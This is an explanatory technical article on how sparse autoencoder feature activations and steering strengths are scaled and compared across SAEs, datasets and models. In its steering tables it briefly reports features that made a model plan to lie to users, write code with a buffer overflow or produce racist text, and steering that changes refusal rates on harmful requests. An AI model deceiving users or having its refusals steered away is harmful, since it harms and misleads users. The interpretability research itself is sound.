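# Units for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Activations and Steering Strengths

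## Why raw activations and steering coefficients have no common scale

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a very large learned set. Many features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Researchers use features to study what a model represents and to change what it does.

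A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature has an activation on every token (a word or a piece of one). Steering, which means pushing the model's state along a feature while the model runs, needs a coefficient that sets the size of the push. Neither number has a unit, and an activation of 6 in one SAE can describe the same event as 3 in another and 0.3 in a third. Researchers therefore divide by the largest activation seen in a dataset, the spread of activations over that dataset, the length of the model's state vector, or the total variance. Each divisor gives the result a slightly different meaning, and choosing between them starts with understanding where the raw numbers come from.

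### From the residual stream to an activation

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector per token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. The running total is called the residual stream. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call it the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones, and note that a single layer's update is typically a small fraction of the total.

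Call the residual-stream vector of one token x, and let it have D entries. For each feature i, the SAE stores an encoder row eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. The encoder computes the raw activation:

aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its activation and sums them, together with a constant vector b₀:

x̂ = b₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. It never matches x exactly, and the remainder r = x − x̂ is the error term.

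The function σ makes most activations zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU also zeroes any value below a threshold θᵢ, learned separately for each feature. TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. Each sum therefore has few nonzero terms compared with the number of learned features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built SAEs with up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were nonzero on an average token.

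### Adding and clamping

The simpler way to steer is to add a multiple of the decoder vector dᵢ. The experimenter picks a steering coefficient α and replaces x with x + αdᵢ on every token, regardless of the feature's activation there. The added vector has length |α| × ‖dᵢ‖, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ.

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a target t. Templeton and colleagues split x into a reconstruction and an error term, replace aᵢ with t in the reconstruction, and leave the error term unchanged. The new state is x + (t − aᵢ)dᵢ, so the push depends on the current activation. With a decoder vector of length 1 and a target of 5, the push is 5 where the feature is inactive, 2 where its activation is 3, and −3 where its activation is 8. In the last case, clamping weakens the feature. With a target of zero, clamping subtracts aᵢdᵢ from the residual stream, as Liu and Deng (2026) point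 out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. Negative targets also work, although a ReLU encoder never outputs a negative activation.

Most features are inactive on most tokens, so adding with α = 5 and clamping at t = 5 have the same effect over most of a text. They differ only on tokens where the feature was already active.

Steering numbers can mean different things even within one paper. Templeton and colleagues give clamping targets as multiples of the feature's largest activation over the training data. For comparison, they also added vectors computed from a handful of example texts by subtracting the mean state on negative examples from the mean on positive ones, and they tuned the multiplier by hand to the nearest 0.1. A 2 therefore means twice the feature's maximum activation in the first experiment and twice the difference between two means in the second.

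### Encoder and decoder can trade scale

Multiplying one feature's encoder row and bias by any positive number c, and dividing its decoder vector dᵢ by c, doesn't change a ReLU SAE's reconstruction of any input. The ReLU's input scales by c, so the activation aᵢ does too, and the product aᵢdᵢ stays the same. Each feature can have its own c, so even within one SAE, feature A's activation may be higher than feature B's only because of the scales their weights happened to reach in training.

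*Aligned Training* (2026) calls this property homogeneity and explains why it causes a problem in training. The classic SAE loss adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, to the reconstruction error. Training can then lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. One standard remedy is to rescale every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. Another is to multiply each activation in the penalty by its decoder vector's length, which lets the lengths vary without affecting the penalty when the activations shrink to match.

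Anthropic moved from the first remedy to the second in 2024. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes this as probably the most important change to its training recipe, and gives a starting length for the decoder vectors between 0.05 and 1, "set in an unprincipled way". The loss does not fix their final length. To simplify later analysis, the team multiplies eᵢ and bᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖ and divides dᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖ after training, which is the rescaling above with c = ‖dᵢ‖. Predictions do not change, every decoder vector has length 1, and the raw activation now equals the old activation times the old length. Templeton and colleagues use "feature activation" to mean this product.

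With JumpReLU, the threshold θᵢ must also be multiplied by c to preserve the symmetry. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the value entering it is 1.5, so the feature is inactive. Doubling the encoder row and bias raises that value to 3, and if the threshold stays at 2, the feature now fires on tokens where it used to be zero. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues store thresholds as logarithms in the training set-up Anthropic described in January 2025, so the correction there is to add log c.

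Rescaling a single feature can change a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction, because TopK compares features' values with one another. For example, if K is 1, feature A has a value of 4 and a decoder vector of length 1, and feature B has a value of 3 and a decoder vector of length 2, TopK keeps A. Doubling B's encoder row and bias and halving its decoder vector leaves B's potential contribution at 6 but raises its value from 3 to 6. TopK then keeps B and drops A, which changes the reconstruction. With plain TopK, rescaling is sure to preserve the reconstruction only if every feature is scaled by the same c.

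*Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, avoids the problem by ranking features by activation times decoder length. In the example, B ranks first both times. OpenMOSS's *Models*, the documentation of a current SAE library, describes the same rule as the default. The code multiplies activations by decoder length to select features, then divides the length out again, so the selection no longer depends on the arbitrary scale but the output activations still do. The library also applies the rule to JumpReLU. The threshold then acts on the product, so it can stay the same when scale shifts between encoder and decoder.

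The rule for rescaling a feature also depends on whether the SAE is still in training or has been saved. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens library, SAEs trained with BatchTopK (a version of TopK that ranks values across a whole batch of tokens) are saved in JumpReLU form. After that conversion, anyone rescaling a feature also has to rescale its threshold.

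Some newer SAE designs remove the input's length from the activation. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) studies SAEs that score a feature by the angle between it and the input. In one family, activations lie between 0 and 1, and a separate step after decoding restores the vector's length. An activation of 0.8 therefore represents contributions of different sizes to the reconstructions of a short vector and a long one. A second family gives features a learned exponent, so the value before sparsification grows as the input's length raised to that power. Doubling the input's length multiplies the value by 2 if the exponent is 1 and by about 1.4 if it is 0.5.

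### Rescaled inputs

Researchers also rescale activations before passing them to the SAE. Residual-stream vectors differ greatly in length across models and layers, and the training loss depends on that length. If all inputs grow tenfold, the squared reconstruction error grows a hundredfold but an L1 penalty grows only tenfold, so a sparsity setting that worked on one model can fail on another. Dividing the inputs by a constant fixes this. Anthropic says it rescales inputs so that the same penalty weight means the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

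Research groups use different constants to normalize activations. Templeton and colleagues scale activations so that the average squared length equals D, but the April update they cite for the recipe sets the average length to √D. The two agree only if all vectors are equally long. If half the vectors have length 1 and half have length 3, the mean length is 2 but the root mean square is about 2.24, which is 12 percent higher. Lieberum and colleagues scale to an average squared length of 1, which makes their activations smaller than Templeton and colleagues' by a factor of √D. In a model with D = 4,096 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both schemes, the same feature's activation on the same token would be 64 times higher under Templeton and colleagues' scheme.

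What matters to a user is whether anyone undoes the scaling afterwards. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, the answer is yes, and the appendix gives the algebra. During training the encoder works on x/C − b₀, where C is the scaling constant. The released version works on x directly, with these replacements:

- bᵢ becomes Cbᵢ − C(eᵢ · b₀)
- b₀ becomes Cb₀
- θᵢ becomes Cθᵢ

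The encoder rows and decoder vectors stay the same. The JumpReLU's input and threshold are both C times their training values, so the same features fire, with activations C times as large. Because the decoder vectors have length 1, a released Gemma Scope activation is a distance in Gemma 2's residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) follows the same procedure for Gemma 3, with a separate constant for each layer in the models that span several layers.

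In OpenMOSS's library, the scale of the activations depends on a setting. By default, the library scales inputs to an average length of √D, using one number for the whole dataset. The user can fold this number into the weights on loading, which multiplies every activation by N/√D, where N is the average length of the original vectors. Folding is off by default. With D = 4,096 and N = 320, the factor is 5, so the same weights file can give an activation of 2 without folding and 10 with it, for the same feature on the same token. The reconstruction is the same either way once the output is scaled back. When an SAE-like network takes its input from one place in the model and predicts another, folding also rescales the decoder vectors by the ratio of the two average lengths, so a vector with length 1 in training may not have length 1 afterwards.

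Forgetting the scaling step is worse than using the wrong unit because it can turn features off. Suppose the encoder row gives eᵢ · x = 12 on correctly scaled input and the bias is −2, for an activation of 10. If the input vector is ten times too short, the sum is 1.2 − 2, which is negative, so the feature doesn't activate. A change of unit alone would have left its activation at 1. Lieberum and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they ran SAEs for the base model on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Rescaling the tuned model's vectors to the base model's average length made the SAEs use fewer features per token and made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse.

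One constant per dataset is the easy case, since a single multiplication reverses it. Other schemes have no single constant to fold in:

- **Scaling per token.** *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) takes residual-stream vectors just after layer normalisation, which gives every token equal weight regardless of its original length. *ScopeSAE* (2026) pools vectors from several layers and stores each token's mean and spread so that it can reverse the step later. If one token's scale is 2 and another's is 20, an activation of 4 along a unit decoder vector is a distance of 8 on the first and 80 on the second.
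- **Scaling per coordinate.** *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) standardises each of the D coordinates separately for training. Going back to the model's scale multiplies each coordinate by its own standard deviation, so two decoder vectors of equal length in training can end up with very different lengths in the model.

The cross-language paper also runs its main interventions at the model's native scale, and reports that results on representative layers were stable when it tried the standardised scale instead. This check is useful because few readers could tell from an activation value which scale it is on. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) avoids the problem by folding the mean and standard deviation of the inputs into the weights after training. It then rescales the decoder vectors to length 1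 and adjusts the encoder so that the output does not change.

### Contribution size

Measuring how far a feature moves the reconstruction removes both kinds of arbitrariness. This distance, the contribution size, is the raw activation aᵢ times the decoder vector's length ‖dᵢ‖, in the model's original scale. If the SAE's inputs were divided by C and its weights do not yet correct for this, the contribution size is C × aᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖.

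| Raw activation | Decoder length | Inputs divided by | Contribution size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

The first two rows describe the same event in two notations, and the last row also describes that event. In the third row, the activation and decoder length are the same as in the first, but the model's state moves ten times as far.

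Steering coefficients convert the same way, but the conversion depends on where the steering is applied. Suppose an SAE was trained on inputs divided by 10, and two experimenters both report a coefficient of 3. One clamps an inactive feature to 3 inside the SAE and scales the output back up, which adds 30 times the feature's decoder vector to the model's residual stream. The other adds 3 times the same vector directly to the residual stream, so the intervention is a tenth as large.

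Contribution size still has no common scale across layers or models. Lieberum and colleagues found that raw vector lengths vary over several orders of magnitude between the layers and sites they covered. A contribution of 30 is large in a vector of length 60 but small in one of length 3,000. The same problem affects one SAE type that stops encoding when the unexplained remainder is shorter than a fixed threshold. In the SAELens guide, Decode Research advises that a suitable threshold may be 10 or even 50, depending on the model and layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how every block in Llama models normalises the residual stream before using it. The effect of a steering vector on a block therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. Training can also distort contribution size, since sparsity penalties tend to shrink activations.

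### What a unit has to do

Four tests separate the units in use.

1. **Is it unchanged by rescaling?** Trading scale between encoder and decoder, or dividing the inputs by a constant and correcting for it, should leave the number alone.
2. **Is it stable across datasets?** A unit that depends on a reference collection of text can change when someone swaps or enlarges the collection, with the model and the SAE untouched.
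3. **Is it comparable across layers and models?** Equal numbers should mean something similar in a small model's second layer and a large model's fortieth.
4. **Is it defined beyond the observed range?** This one comes from steering. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required clamping a feature outside the range it showed on the training data, sometimes to negative values, and a unit that stops at the largest observed activation cannot express such a setting.

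Raw activations and raw steering coefficients fail the first and third tests. They pass the second because, for a fixed SAE, they depend only on the token or on the experimenter's choice, and they pass the fourth because any number is allowed. Contribution size passes the first, second and fourth tests but still fails the third, and calculating it requires the decoder length and the input constant.

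## Fractions and multiples of a feature's maximum activation

Unlike contribution size, an activation divided by the same feature's largest activation requires neither the decoder length nor the input constant, because both cancel.

Let Mᵢ be the largest raw activation of feature i in some reference dataset. Dividing an activation aᵢ by Mᵢ expresses it as a multiple of the maximum. In steering, the multiple is t/Mᵢ when clamping the feature to a target t, and α/Mᵢ when adding αdᵢ. If Mᵢ is 8, an activation of 2 is 0.25 of the maximum, and a clamping target of 40 is 5 times the maximum. Doubling the feature's encoder row and bias doubles both the activation and the maximum, to 4 and 16, so the fraction is still 0.25.

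Adding a feature's direction at k times its maximum activation moves the residual stream k times as far as the feature's largest contribution in the reference data. The multiple k can be greater than 1 or negative, so the unit can also describe steering strengths that never occur naturally.

Besides the strongest examples for each feature, Templeton and colleagues sampled random texts from equal-width bands between zero and the feature's maximum activation. They also had another Claude model rate how well activating texts matched the descriptions of four features. Texts near the top of the range all matched well. At lower activations, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A fraction such as 0.3 could therefore mean that the model was less sure the concept was present, that the text was a less central example, or that the SAE had separated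 its features imperfectly.

The bands also hold very different numbers of tokens. If activations follow an exponential distribution and the maximum is ten times the mean, 63 percent of active tokens fall in the lowest tenth of the range and only 0.7 percent in the upper half. A reading of 0.5 is therefore rare even though it is the midpoint of the range, and so is a score of 5 in methods that scale and round the fraction to a whole number from 0 to 10.

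### Anthropic's clamping convention

In their steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues usually clamped features to between −10 and 10 times the maximum over the SAE's training data, and did so at every token position, including the user's question. Their examples cover a wide range of multiples:

| Feature | Target (× maximum) | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identifies itself as the bridge |
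| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Writes code with a buffer overflow |
| Secrecy | 5 | Plans to lie to the user |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternates between racist text and self-criticism |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Reveals a word it had claimed to forget |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2 | Answers in a more human-like way |

At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The table lists successes but not the smallest multiple that would have worked for each feature. Still, Templeton and colleagues report that the steering strength they needed varied by feature. Dividing by the maximum removes the arbitrary scale of the activations, but the model can still be more sensitive to one feature than to another.

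Surprisingly, a feature needs five or ten times its largest natural value to have a visible effect. Templeton and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is because only one feature is steered at a time. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge would normally activate several related features together, so an experimenter who raises only one would have to raise it further to make up for the others. If five features with nearly parallel decoder vectors each contribute 4, together they move the state by about 20, and one of them alone would have to be five times as strong to match that.

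*Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures steerability as the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed improvement in behaviour. It reports that a feature whose decoder vector sits in a dense cluster of others can cross a threshold for refusing requests at a much smaller coefficient than an isolated feature. A push along a clustered feature also moves the state along its close neighbours, which an isolated feature lacks. If two unit decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 6 along the other. Researchers can measure this crowding from the decoder weights before steering, but not from a feature's maximum activation.

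Some papers multiply a feature's current value rather than its maximum. One experiment in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this on each token, and accuracy on a knowledge test drops sharply for factors above 500. That number is not comparable with Anthropic's 100×, because its effect depends on the feature's current value. A factor of 500 raises a feature at 2 percent of its maximum to 10 times the maximum, raises a feature at its maximum to 500 times the maximum, and leaves a feature at zero unchanged.

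### One usable range for 29 features

The best evidence that the unit makes different features comparable comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model. The team steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, using nine steering factors across an arbitrarily chosen range of −20 to 20. At each setting, it measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside that range. The team had not expected the features to share a range. Results on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, were similar.

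It is not quite clear how Anthropic steered the model. Anthropic writes that steering adds a constant in the direction of the feature, but refers readers for the precise method to Templeton and colleagues, who instead clamp the feature's activation. The unit of the steering factor also comes from that earlier paper, so a factor of 5 presumably means five times the feature's maximum activation.

The choice between adding and clamping matters little at a factor of 5, where adding shifts the feature's activation by 5M and clamping shifts it by at least 4M, as long as the original activation does not exceed M. The choice matters more at a factor of 0, where adding changes nothing but clamping removes the feature. The accuracy curves fluctuate near a factor of 0, which Anthropic attributes to noise from sampling only ten answers per question.

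The shared range is real support for the unit, but several things limit it:

- **The features may have had similar maxima.** In that case raw coefficients would have shown a shared range too. A proper test would plot the same accuracy curves against contribution size and check whether the 29 features then spread apart. The post lists no maxima, so readers cannot run it.
- **The grid was coarse.** Nine evenly spaced factors from −20 to 20 would lie 5 apart. A feature that starts to damage the model at 6 and another that starts at 9 would then look the same, since both are harmless at 5 and harmful at 10.
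- **The features came from one SAE on one layer of one model.** They also covered neighbouring topics, and 29 is a tiny sample of the millions in that SAE.

The study also found a common limit on damage, but the features differed in how strongly they affected behaviour. Between −5 and 5, a feature for anti-abortion views changed how often the model chose anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration changed it by 3.9 percent. The same multiple can therefore be safe for two features even when one affects a given behaviour over five times as much as the other.

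### The same multiple in four models

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steered four models by multiples of each feature's maximum. They added the push at the last token of the prompt, once in each direction, and counted how often the model's top choice for the first token of its answer changed. They did this for two sets of features, one chosen with a statistical importance test and one by the size of a regression coefficient. At one times the maximum, the answer changed this often:

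| Model | Features from importance test | Features from regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 2.7% |

In both sets, the rate for GPT-2 is at least about four times the rate for Gemma 2 9B. Within each model, the way the researchers picked the features changes the rate by about as much. Some of the gap between models could come from differences in the selected features and in which prompts were easy for each model, but "one times the maximum" clearly does not correspond to a fixed amount of influence.

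The effect also doesn't grow in proportion to the multiple. Guo and colleagues predicted each feature's effect from the model's gradient, which assumes that doubling the steering strength doubles the effect. At 1× the maximum, the predictions were good, with a median ratio of actual to predicted effect between 0.97 and 1.01. At 5×, they were off by more than half for 65 to 74 percent of the features from the importance test. The effect at 1× or 10× is therefore hard to predict from a result at 5×.

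Guo and colleagues measured maximum activations on 1,755 short prompts from eleven tasks, such as naming capital cities and adding numbers, while Templeton and colleagues used the SAE's whole training set. A feature would probably have a much lower maximum on the short prompts than on the training set, so steering at 5× the maximum could be weaker in Guo and colleagues' paper than in Templeton and colleagues', even on the same model.

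Other researchers don't expect a usable range to transfer. *ScopeSAE* describes the range as specific to each pairing of method and model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamp features of Gemma 2 9B to 20 raw values from 100 to 575 and keep the best-scoring value for each pair of feature and label. AxBench, the steering benchmark they use, instead applies one setting to every feature. Their search takes 20 responses at each value, or 400 per pair, most of which a good unit would make unnecessary.

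### The maximum grows with the dataset

A feature's maximum activation is its highest activation on any single token in the dataset, so adding more text can raise it but never lower it.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if the nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m. Sort n of them from smallest to largest. The smallest averages m/n. An exponential distribution has no memory, so the other n − 1 values in effect start again from there, and the next gap averages m/(n − 1). The last gap averages m. Adding up the gaps gives the expected maximum:

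E[max] = m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ m(ln n + 0.58)

The expected maximum is 9.8m with 10,000 active tokens and 14.4m with 1,000,000. An activation of 3m is 0.31 of the smaller maximum and 0.21 of the larger. Every fraction shrinks by about a third, although the model, the SAE and the token are the same. A steering target set as a multiple of the maximum grows instead. A factor of 5 gives a target of 49m with the smaller dataset and 72m with the larger, which is 47 percent more.

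Datasets differ in size. Neuronpedia, a website with pages about individual features, lists 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens) as the basis for one feature of Gemma 2 2B, and twice as many prompts for a feature of another model. Doubling the data adds 0.69m to the expected maximum, or only 7 percent when the maximum is 9.8m.

Differences in firing rate can matter more, because n counts only the tokens on which the feature is active. In a sample of 2.1 million tokens, a feature that fires on 0.5 percent of them has about 10,500 active tokens and an expected maximum of 9.8m. One that fires on 0.001 percent has 21 active tokens and an expected maximum of 3.6m. If both have the same mean when active, an activation of 3m is 0.31 of the expected maximum for the common feature and 0.82 for the rare one. Clamping both to 5× their expected maximum sets the common feature 2.7 times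 as high as the rare one. This happens even when both features are measured on the same corpus, so the problem affects comparisons within a single SAE.

The maximum also varies by chance from sample to sample. Under the same assumption, its standard deviation is about 1.28m regardless of the dataset's size. With 10,000 active tokens, that is 13 percent of the maximum, so two equally large samples of the same kind of text can easily give units that differ by a tenth.

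Real activations need not be exponential, and the shape of the upper tail strongly affects how much the maximum grows with dataset size. If activations follow the positive half of a normal distribution, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 active tokens raises the maximum by about a quarter. If the share of activations above x falls as 1/x³, the same increase in tokens makes the maximum 4.6 times as large. Two features in one SAE can have differently shaped tails, in which case no single correction for dataset size works for both.

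### Unrepresentative text and single outliers

The dataset's content matters as well as its size. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text with no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format in which people use Claude, then steered the model in that format. This could matter for the dialogue and assistants feature in the last row of their table above. The feature responds especially reliably to prompts in the conversational format, but its unit comes from data with no such prompts.

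If such a feature peaks at 4 on web text but reaches 10 on a token in a conversation, its activation on that token is 2.5 times the maximum, which is outside the usual range of 0 to 1. Clamping the feature to "twice the maximum" sets it to 8, so an experimenter trying to amplify it would weaken it on that token. Adding to the activation avoids this problem because a positive coefficient always increases it, but the size of the increase still depends on the web text used to measure the maximum.

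One odd token can distort the scale as much as a mismatched corpus. Suppose a feature's activations range from 0 to 10 on thousands of tokens, but a garbled string in the dataset produces a 40. Every other activation, expressed as a fraction of the maximum, drops to a quarter of its previous value, and a steering factor of 5 means a strength of 200 instead of 50. Guo and colleagues sensibly exclude the first token of each prompt from their maxima, because in many language models that token has an abnormally long residual-stream vector and could set the maximum for an unrelated feature.

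### Mean activation on successful answers

An average is much less sensitive to a single token. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, set steering coefficients from averages. Their method looks for features whose activations correlate with success on a task, and adds each chosen feature's decoder vector with this coefficient:

cᵢ = (sum of zᵢⱼ over the successful samples j) / (number of successful samples)

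Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature i while the model generates answer j. More data makes this average more precise but does not tend to raise it. Cho and colleagues put the minimum at about 100 samples and found that results stabilized at around 4,000.

The coefficients are still raw activations. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reuses 16 of them for Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from 0.342 for a feature in layer 16 to 1.120 for one in layer 28. Dividing by a feature's average activation on successful answers makes that average the unit, 1×.

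That average includes answers on which the feature stayed at zero. A feature that reaches 8 on a quarter of the successful answers and stays at zero on the rest has a coefficient of 2, the same as a feature that is at 2 on all of them. The unit also depends on the task, so the same feature has a different coefficient for refusing harmful requests than for answering multiple-choice questions.

Extreme values still have some effect. When an answer has several tokens, Cho and colleagues usually take the feature's largest activation over them as zᵢⱼ, and then average these maxima over answers. By the formula above, an answer with 10 active tokens has an expected maximum of 2.9m and one with 200 has 5.9m, so longer answers produce larger coefficients. For long mathematical solutions, Cho and colleagues found that coefficients from maxima were too large for stable steering, so they used the mean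 over tokens instead. Means did much worse on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the refusal rate was 44.6 percent without steering, 67.5 percent with maxima and zero with means. The choice between maxima and means also affected which features they selected, so the coefficients may not explain all of that difference.

They also multiplied all coefficients by a common scale on Gemma 2 2B:

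| Scale | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5× | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1× | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5× | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2× | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The model collapses at 2× the mean. Because a mean is smaller than a maximum, this may be less than 1× in Anthropic's units, far inside its range of −5 to 5. One likely reason the model collapses at such a low setting is that Cho and colleagues' strongest variants add a feature in each of many layers at once, and the effects accumulate. A usable range for one feature in one layer does not apply when steering many layers this way.

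Between 1.5× and 2×, refusals of harmful requests fall by 53 percentage points, but MMLU accuracy falls by only 1.5. A refusal takes many tokens, so steering has more chances to disrupt it than a multiple-choice answer, which takes one. Anthropic based its range of −5 to 5 mainly on multiple-choice accuracy. It saw a similar pattern in sample texts, but the range could well be narrower for long answers.

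## Quantiles and standard deviations over a dataset

A feature's maximum comes from a single token, while quantiles and standard deviations use all of its activations in a dataset. A quantile gives an activation's rank, and a standard deviation gives the typical distance from the mean. Both depend heavily on whether the calculation includes the tokens where the feature is zero, which for most features are nearly all the tokens in the dataset.

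### Active and all-token quantiles

The active quantile of an activation is its rank among the tokens on which the feature is nonzero. The all-token quantile is its rank among all tokens, zeros included. Let p be the firing rate, the share of tokens on which the feature is nonzero. If an activation has active quantile q, a share 1 − q of the active tokens lie above it, which is p(1 − q) of all tokens. The all-token quantile Q is therefore:

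Q = 1 − p(1 − q)

For a feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, the activation exceeds the median active value on only 0.05 percent of all tokens. An ordinary activation of this feature is therefore at the 99.95th percentile over all tokens.

| Firing rate | Active median, as all-token percentile | Active 90th percentile, as all-token percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95th | 99th |
| 1% | 99.5th | 99.9th |
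| 0.1% | 99.95th | 99.99th |
| 0.01% | 99.995th | 99.999th |

Real features are often in the middle rows. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports median firing rates of 0.24, 0.43 and 1.10 percent for three kinds of SAE. The gap narrows for features that fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features active on more than 10 percent of tokens. For a feature active on half of all tokens, the median over active tokens is the 75th percentile over all tokens.

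An all-token quantile depends on both how strongly and how often a feature fires. The 99.9th percentile over all tokens is the active 90th percentile for a feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens, the active median for one that fires on 0.2 percent, and zero for one that fires on 0.05 percent. Firing rates within one SAE easily differ this much. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that log firing rates are roughly normally distributed across features. Active quantiles are better for comparing strength because they don't change if a concept becomes more common in the text.

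Computing quantiles over a feature's active values requires a rule for what counts as active. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counts a feature as active only when its activation exceeds 20 percent of its maximum over 17.5 million tokens, because maxima vary too widely for one absolute threshold to suit every feature. If a feature's nonzero activations are exponentially distributed with mean m and the maximum is 9.8m, an activation of 3m is at the 95th percentile of all nonzero values but only at the 65th percentile of those above the 20 percent threshold.

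### What ranks gain and lose

Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a positive constant preserves their order, so moving scale between the encoder and decoder doesn't change an activation's quantile. Outliers also have little effect. With 10,000 active tokens, a single garbled string like the one described earlier shifts the other ranks by at most 0.01 percentage points. More text of the same kind makes a quantile more precise without tending to raise it.

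However, ranks don't preserve the distances between activations. If activations are exponentially distributed with mean m, going from the 50th to the 59th percentile raises the activation by 0.2m, while going from the 90th to the 99th raises it by 2.3m. Gaps in the distribution make this worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes, anecdotally, that activations often cluster around several values, especially in early layers. If half of a feature's active values are near 1 and half are near 10, the 49th and 51st percentiles differ by about 9.

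Quantiles also can't distinguish between values at or above the largest observed activation. Clamping a feature to its maximum and clamping it to ten times its maximum both give a quantile of 1, although Templeton and colleagues saw very different behaviour at such settings. Quantiles are therefore unsuitable for most steering with SAE features. They are more useful for reading activations. For example, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to choose example texts with a range of activation strengths for automated descriptions.

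### How many tokens a high quantile needs

To contain k active tokens above the active quantile q, a dataset needs on average k / (p(1 − q)) tokens. With k = 10, that gives:

| Firing rate | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |

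Ten tokens above the quantile are a reasonable minimum for estimating it. If activations are exponentially distributed with mean m, and k tokens lie above the quantile, the standard error of the estimate is about m/√k. For k = 10 this is 0.32m, which is 7 percent of the 99th percentile (4.6m) and a quarter of the standard error of the maximum (1.28m). Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to be similar, so more than ten are probably needed.

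The 2.1 million tokens behind the Neuronpedia page described earlier are enough to estimate the 99th percentile of a feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens. A feature that fires on 0.01 percent has about 210 active tokens in that sample, and only two of them are above its 99th percentile. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) keeps features with at least 10 active samples and a firing rate above 0.01 percent. Ten values are enough for a rough median, but their 99th percentile is close to the maximum.

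Some features have no activations to rank in a modest corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) samples 2,000 features of Apertus-8B to obtain 250 whose maximum activation over the evaluation text exceeds a threshold. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, it needs to sample only 300. The thresholds are 100 for Apertus and 0.1 for Pythia because the two models' activations differ in scale.

### Capping a projection at a percentile

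Percentiles work for an intervention that keeps a model inside its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) uses one to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful persona. The direction it controls is the model's average residual-stream vector over responses in its default persona minus the average over responses in which it fully plays other characters, so it is not an SAE feature.

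A residual-stream vector h has a projection ⟨h, v⟩ on this axis v, which measures how far h lies along it. The intervention, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The cap sets a minimum projection, despite its name. If v has length 1 and τ is 10, a projection of 7 rises to 10, while a projection of 12 stays the same.

Lu and colleagues set τ to a percentile of the projections over 912,000 samples, in which the model either acted as its default self or played another character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles over various ranges of layers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities. It was also close to the average projection of default responses, so the cap keeps the projection near its typical value.

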